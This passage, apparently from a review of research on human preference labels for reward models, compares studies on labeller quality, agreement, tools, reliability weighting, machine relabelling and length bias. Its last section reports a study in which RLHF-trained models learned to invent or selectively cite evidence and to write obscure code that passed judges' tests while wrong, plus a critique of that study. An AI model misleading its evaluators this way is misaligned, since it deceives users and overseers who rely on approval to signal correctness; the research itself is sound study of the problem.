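| Keep everyone | 100 | 23 points | 5.3 |
| Drop the weaker labellers' work | 80 | 25 points | 5.0 |
| Replace them before labelling starts | 100 | 25 points | 6.3 |

Dropping the weaker labellers' work loses about 5% of the information, while replacing those labellers beforehand gains about 18%. By this measure, dropping a small group helps only if its margin over chance (50%) is less than about half the average margin. Labellers in the 2020 project agreed with the researchers 73% of the time on average, so the cut-off would be about 61 or 62%. Even on the hardest comparisons, the least proficient labellers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time.

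The team had also dismissed its weakest labellers during the project, so few very poor ones may have been left to remove. The result would probably have been different if the weaker labellers had all taken the same shortcut, because removing their labels would then have reduced a bias as well as the amount of data.

Low-confidence labels are also useful because people tend to be least confident when two summaries are close in quality. A reward model that never trains on close comparisons may perform poorly once the policy improves and most of its outputs are good.

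In 2026, Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on the final policy, using the MultiPref dataset, in which crowd workers and experts judged the same answers. They removed the labels with the lowest confidence and trained a language model directly on the rest. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two sets of prompts for which a language model compares the policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. The win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 43.7% to 45.2%. On AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rate fell from 39.5% to 38.7%, while the win rate corrected for length rose from 35.6% to 36.1%. These changes are too small and inconsistent to be strong evidence that filtering helps.

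### Easy and difficult comparisons

Even careful labellers may disagree when a comparison is difficult. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives one example of disagreement and one of agreement from OpenAI's 2020 data. In the first, 22 labellers split evenly between two summaries that both described someone deciding whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones on a road trip across the US. In the second, all 22 labellers rejected a hard-to-follow summary of a post about dating a married man who still lives with his wife.

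Gooding and Mansoor took comparisons that more than one labeller had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One set had the highest agreement between labellers, one had the lowest, one matched the spread of agreement in the full dataset, and one was a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The set that matched the full dataset's spread of agreement produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set produced clearly the least accurate.

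They then compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. In the table, 1 means the scores and the ratings put the summaries in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
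| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The evidence for a deliberate spread is weaker here. On average across the four qualities, the deliberate spread did no better than the highest-agreement set, and the random sample did best. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the random sample and the deliberate spread were similar in make-up. But the two sets scored 0.69 and 0.35 respectively for factual consistency, so differences of this size may be due to chance. The result for the lowest-agreement set is more convincing, because that set did worst on all four qualities and on the accuracy test.

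The researchers also used each reward model to train a small summarisation policy. The reward model trained on data with a spread of agreement again gave the best result, and the one trained on the data with the lowest agreement gave the worst. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE instead of having people read them. In 2019, this word-overlap measure had ranked models differently from how people ranked them.

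The study gives a team some reason to keep difficult comparisons in its data. It is little help in deciding which labellers to hire, because the same group of people labelled all the sets, which differed in the comparisons they contained.

### The same labellers with better tools

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *Skywork-Reward-V2* by keeping the labellers the same and changing how they worked. The labellers judged three sets of answer pairs from public datasets, and the sets had similar mixes of task types and of objective and controversial questions.

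For one set, the labellers saw only the conversation and the two answers. For another, they also had notes that a language model had written for each pair, including what a good answer should contain and a guideline for choosing. For the last set, they followed a full checking procedure that required them to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult language models about the answers, but had to make the final decision themselves.

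The researchers added each set of judgements to the same starting data and trained a reward model. The scores below are averages over several public tests of reward models.

| Training data | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting data only | 71.0 | – |
| Plus judgements without help | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus judgements with notes and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Plus judgements with the full checking procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

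Before the experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on each of the three sets to check that the sets were equally useful, and the scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 0.4 from unaided judgements is therefore too small to distinguish from no gain. The notes and guidelines added another 0.7, which is only slightly more than the difference between the sets. Chance differences between the sets are unlikely to explain the much larger gain from the full procedure.

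This is the best evidence here that working conditions affect the value of a label, because the labellers stayed the same. But the experiment did not include training policies on the three sets. Some of the improvement may have come from the language models the labellers consulted. Checking facts and running code presumably take longer, so a team on a fixed budget would get fewer labels.

The project's wider results suggest that more data cannot always make up for poor quality. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting reward model. After checking and filtering, about 290,000 pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to outscore the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. However, language models did most of the checking, guided by a smaller set of human judgements.

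### Giving reliable labellers more weight

Filtering was only a point of comparison for Huang and colleagues, whose main method gives a pair more weight in training when reliable labellers agree on it:

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ (tanh(s) + 1)

P is the share of the vote for the first answer, with more reliable labellers weighted more heavily and tie votes left out. s is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the vote is evenly split. Applying tanh to s gives a smoother scale, on which 0 stays at 0 and 1 becomes 0.76.

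If four equally reliable labellers agree, the pair gets a weight of 0.88. A vote of three to one gives 0.59, and an even split would give 0.50, so disputed pairs still have considerable influence. The method also classifies more pairs as ties (29% in MultiPref, up from 12%) and removes them from training.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref and on HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which several people score each answer. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 with direct preference optimisation, and a language model judged the trained models' answers. Each cell below gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard.

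| Model and dataset | Before preference training | Ordinary training | With reliability weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, MultiPref | 30.3%, 36.9% | 35.6%, 43.7% | 38.3%, 46.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, MultiPref | 49.1%, 74.4% | 50.8%, 78.2% | 52.0%, 77.1% |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 30.3%, 36.9% | 28.8%, 35.0% | 31.8%, 36.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, HelpSteer2 | 49.1%, 74.4% | 44.3%, 74.8% | 46.4%, 76.9% |

The weighting usually helped, but not by much. The researchers also tried two related training methods, for a total of 36 comparisons between ordinary and weighted training. The weighted version did better in 32 of them, and 15 of those gains were statistically significant. Ten of the 15 came from one method, SimPO, which had done very badly on HelpSteer2 without the weighting.

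The HelpSteer2 results are also hard to interpret as evidence about labellers, because the dataset does not identify who gave each score. Huang and colleagues therefore treated all the first-listed scores as one person's work, all the second-listed scores as another's, and so on. The MultiPref results are more informative because that dataset identifies its labellers, but some of them judged too few pairs for the method to estimate their reliability properly.

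### When a language model replaces the labels

In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) tried using GPT-4 to clean HH-RLHF, the public version of the comparisons that Anthropic collected from lightly supervised crowd workers. They asked GPT-4 four times which answer in each pair was better. They dropped pairs on which its choices split evenly, along with pairs that were empty, identical or toxic. This removed about 5% of the training data.

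GPT-4's label differed from the human label on 29% of the remaining pairs, and the researchers apparently used GPT-4's label instead. The cleaned data therefore differ from the original mostly because of this relabelling, rather than the removal of bad examples.

Some of the replaced labels may not have been mistakes. The researchers told GPT-4 to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, while Anthropic had collected judgements of the two separately. GPT-4 chose the same answer as the labellers on 76% of the helpfulness test pairs from Anthropic's early models, but on only 55% of pairs from models that Anthropic had already trained on feedback and kept updating. The two answers in the latter pairs may have been closer in quality.

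The researchers trained two language models on the original and cleaned data, again with direct preference optimisation. A separate reward model, Starling-34B, scored the trained models. The cleaned data raised the average score by 0.3 to 0.8 points, depending on the model and the test. If Starling's scores follow the preference formula, a gap of 0.3 means the higher-scoring answer would be preferred 57% of the time, and a gap of 0.8 means 69%.

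However, Starling agreed with the labels in the cleaned test data about 80% of the time, more often than any other reward model the researchers tested. A policy trained on GPT-4's choices could score well with Starling simply because the two models favour similar responses. The researchers did not have people judge the policies in this experiment.

The same problem affects other attempts to check human labels with a reward model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that an independent reward model often gave the higher score to the answer that human raters in HelpSteer had scored lower. These disagreements could equally be due to mistakes by the raters or by the reward model.

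Small language models can produce useful labels. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compares human labels for HH-RLHF with labels from OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters. A model about ten times as large scored 66.7 on an automatic measure when trained on the machine labels and 65.7 when trained on the human ones. Using only the 30% of machine labels in which OPT-125M was most confident raised the score to 70.0.

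That last result does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that low-confidence labels are worth keeping, because a model's confidence and a person's confidence are different measures. OpenAI also judged success by whether its reward model could predict people's choices, while the later study used an automatic score.

The Skywork project found less benefit from machine labels alone. Having several language models check the pairs raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 for human labellers. The human labellers could use search engines and language models, so the result favours people with good tools over language models working without human guidance. It does not show that people without those tools would also do better.

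### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Improving a reward model is useful only if the policy trained with it also improves. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model with each of four existing reward models of about the same size in *Elephant in the Room*. Three postgraduates then compared each policy's answers with the answers the original labellers had chosen.

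| Reward model | Accuracy on the cleaned test data | Policy won | Tied | Policy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

More accurate reward models generally produced better policies. People judged the answers, which makes this stronger evidence than an automatic score. But the relationship was uneven. The Pythia reward model was only about two points more accurate than Ziya, yet its policy's win rate was 22 points higher. Starling was more accurate than both, but its policy won no more often than Pythia's, although it lost less often.

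The Beaver reward model was less accurate than guessing, but the policy trained with it still won twice as often as it lost. The starting model was probably already better than many of the answers in the dataset. The four reward models also came from different projects, so differences other than accuracy may have affected the policies.

The policy trained with Beaver received the highest average reward during training but turned out worst, while the one trained with Starling received the lowest and turned out best. Each reward model has its own scale, so a team cannot compare policies using rewards from different models.

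Public tests of reward models have similar limits. Liu and colleagues found in the Skywork project that, above about 80% on RewardBench, reward models with higher scores did not consistently do better on other tests. They also cite studies in which RewardBench scores correlated only weakly, and sometimes negatively, with the quality of the trained policy. A gain of one or two points on RewardBench from better labels may therefore make no noticeable difference to the final model.

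### A preference for longer summaries

Labellers' preferences can also change a policy in ways that don't show up in an average score. In OpenAI's 2020 project, the models trained on comparisons learned to write longer summaries, often close to the length limit. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about a third of the performance gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons and a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

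Labellers who followed the instructions would sometimes have been right to choose the longer summary. The instructions ranked capturing the essence of a post first and concision fifth, and a longer summary can include more of the post.

The final judges were the project's own labellers, so if they favoured length too much, that would also have raised the model's win rate. But the largest model still beat the human summaries after the length correction, so length accounted for only part of the improvement.

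### Wrong answers that look right

Even careful labellers may reward a wrong answer if they cannot check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether feedback training makes such answers more convincing. They used programming problems and questions about long stories, all with known answers, so they could measure how often the model was correct separately from how often people approved of its answers.

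For each story question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models. For programming, the researchers based the reward on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

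They then hired 35 people through Upwork to judge the story answers, with three minutes per question, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. People were paid more for correct judgements. But the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, and someone reading 250 words a minute would get through only about a fifth of one in three minutes.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after training | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
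|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

People approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. On the stories, the models learned to invent evidence or select it misleadingly. On programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the judges' own tests despite being wrong.

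The training set-up behind these results had serious problems. Without them, the study would be unusually strong evidence, because people judged the final policy against known answers. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories. The policy often could not find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so persuasiveness was the main thing left to reward.

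Chandna and colleagues repeated the story experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used a newer language model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy remained close to guessing, so access to the full story made a large difference.

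Wen and colleagues replied to critics that they had deliberately limited what the reward model could see, because people with little time cannot check long sources either. This fairly describes some labelling work, but it does not explain why the policy should also lack the information it needed. The original paper also presents the set-up as ordinary practice.

The new experiment measured accuracy automatically and did not repeat the human study, so it cannot show whether people would still accept the improved model's remaining mistakes. Chandna and colleagues also did not rerun the programming experiment, although they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. They suspect this made the original effect larger, but the programming experiment still needs to be repeated properly.
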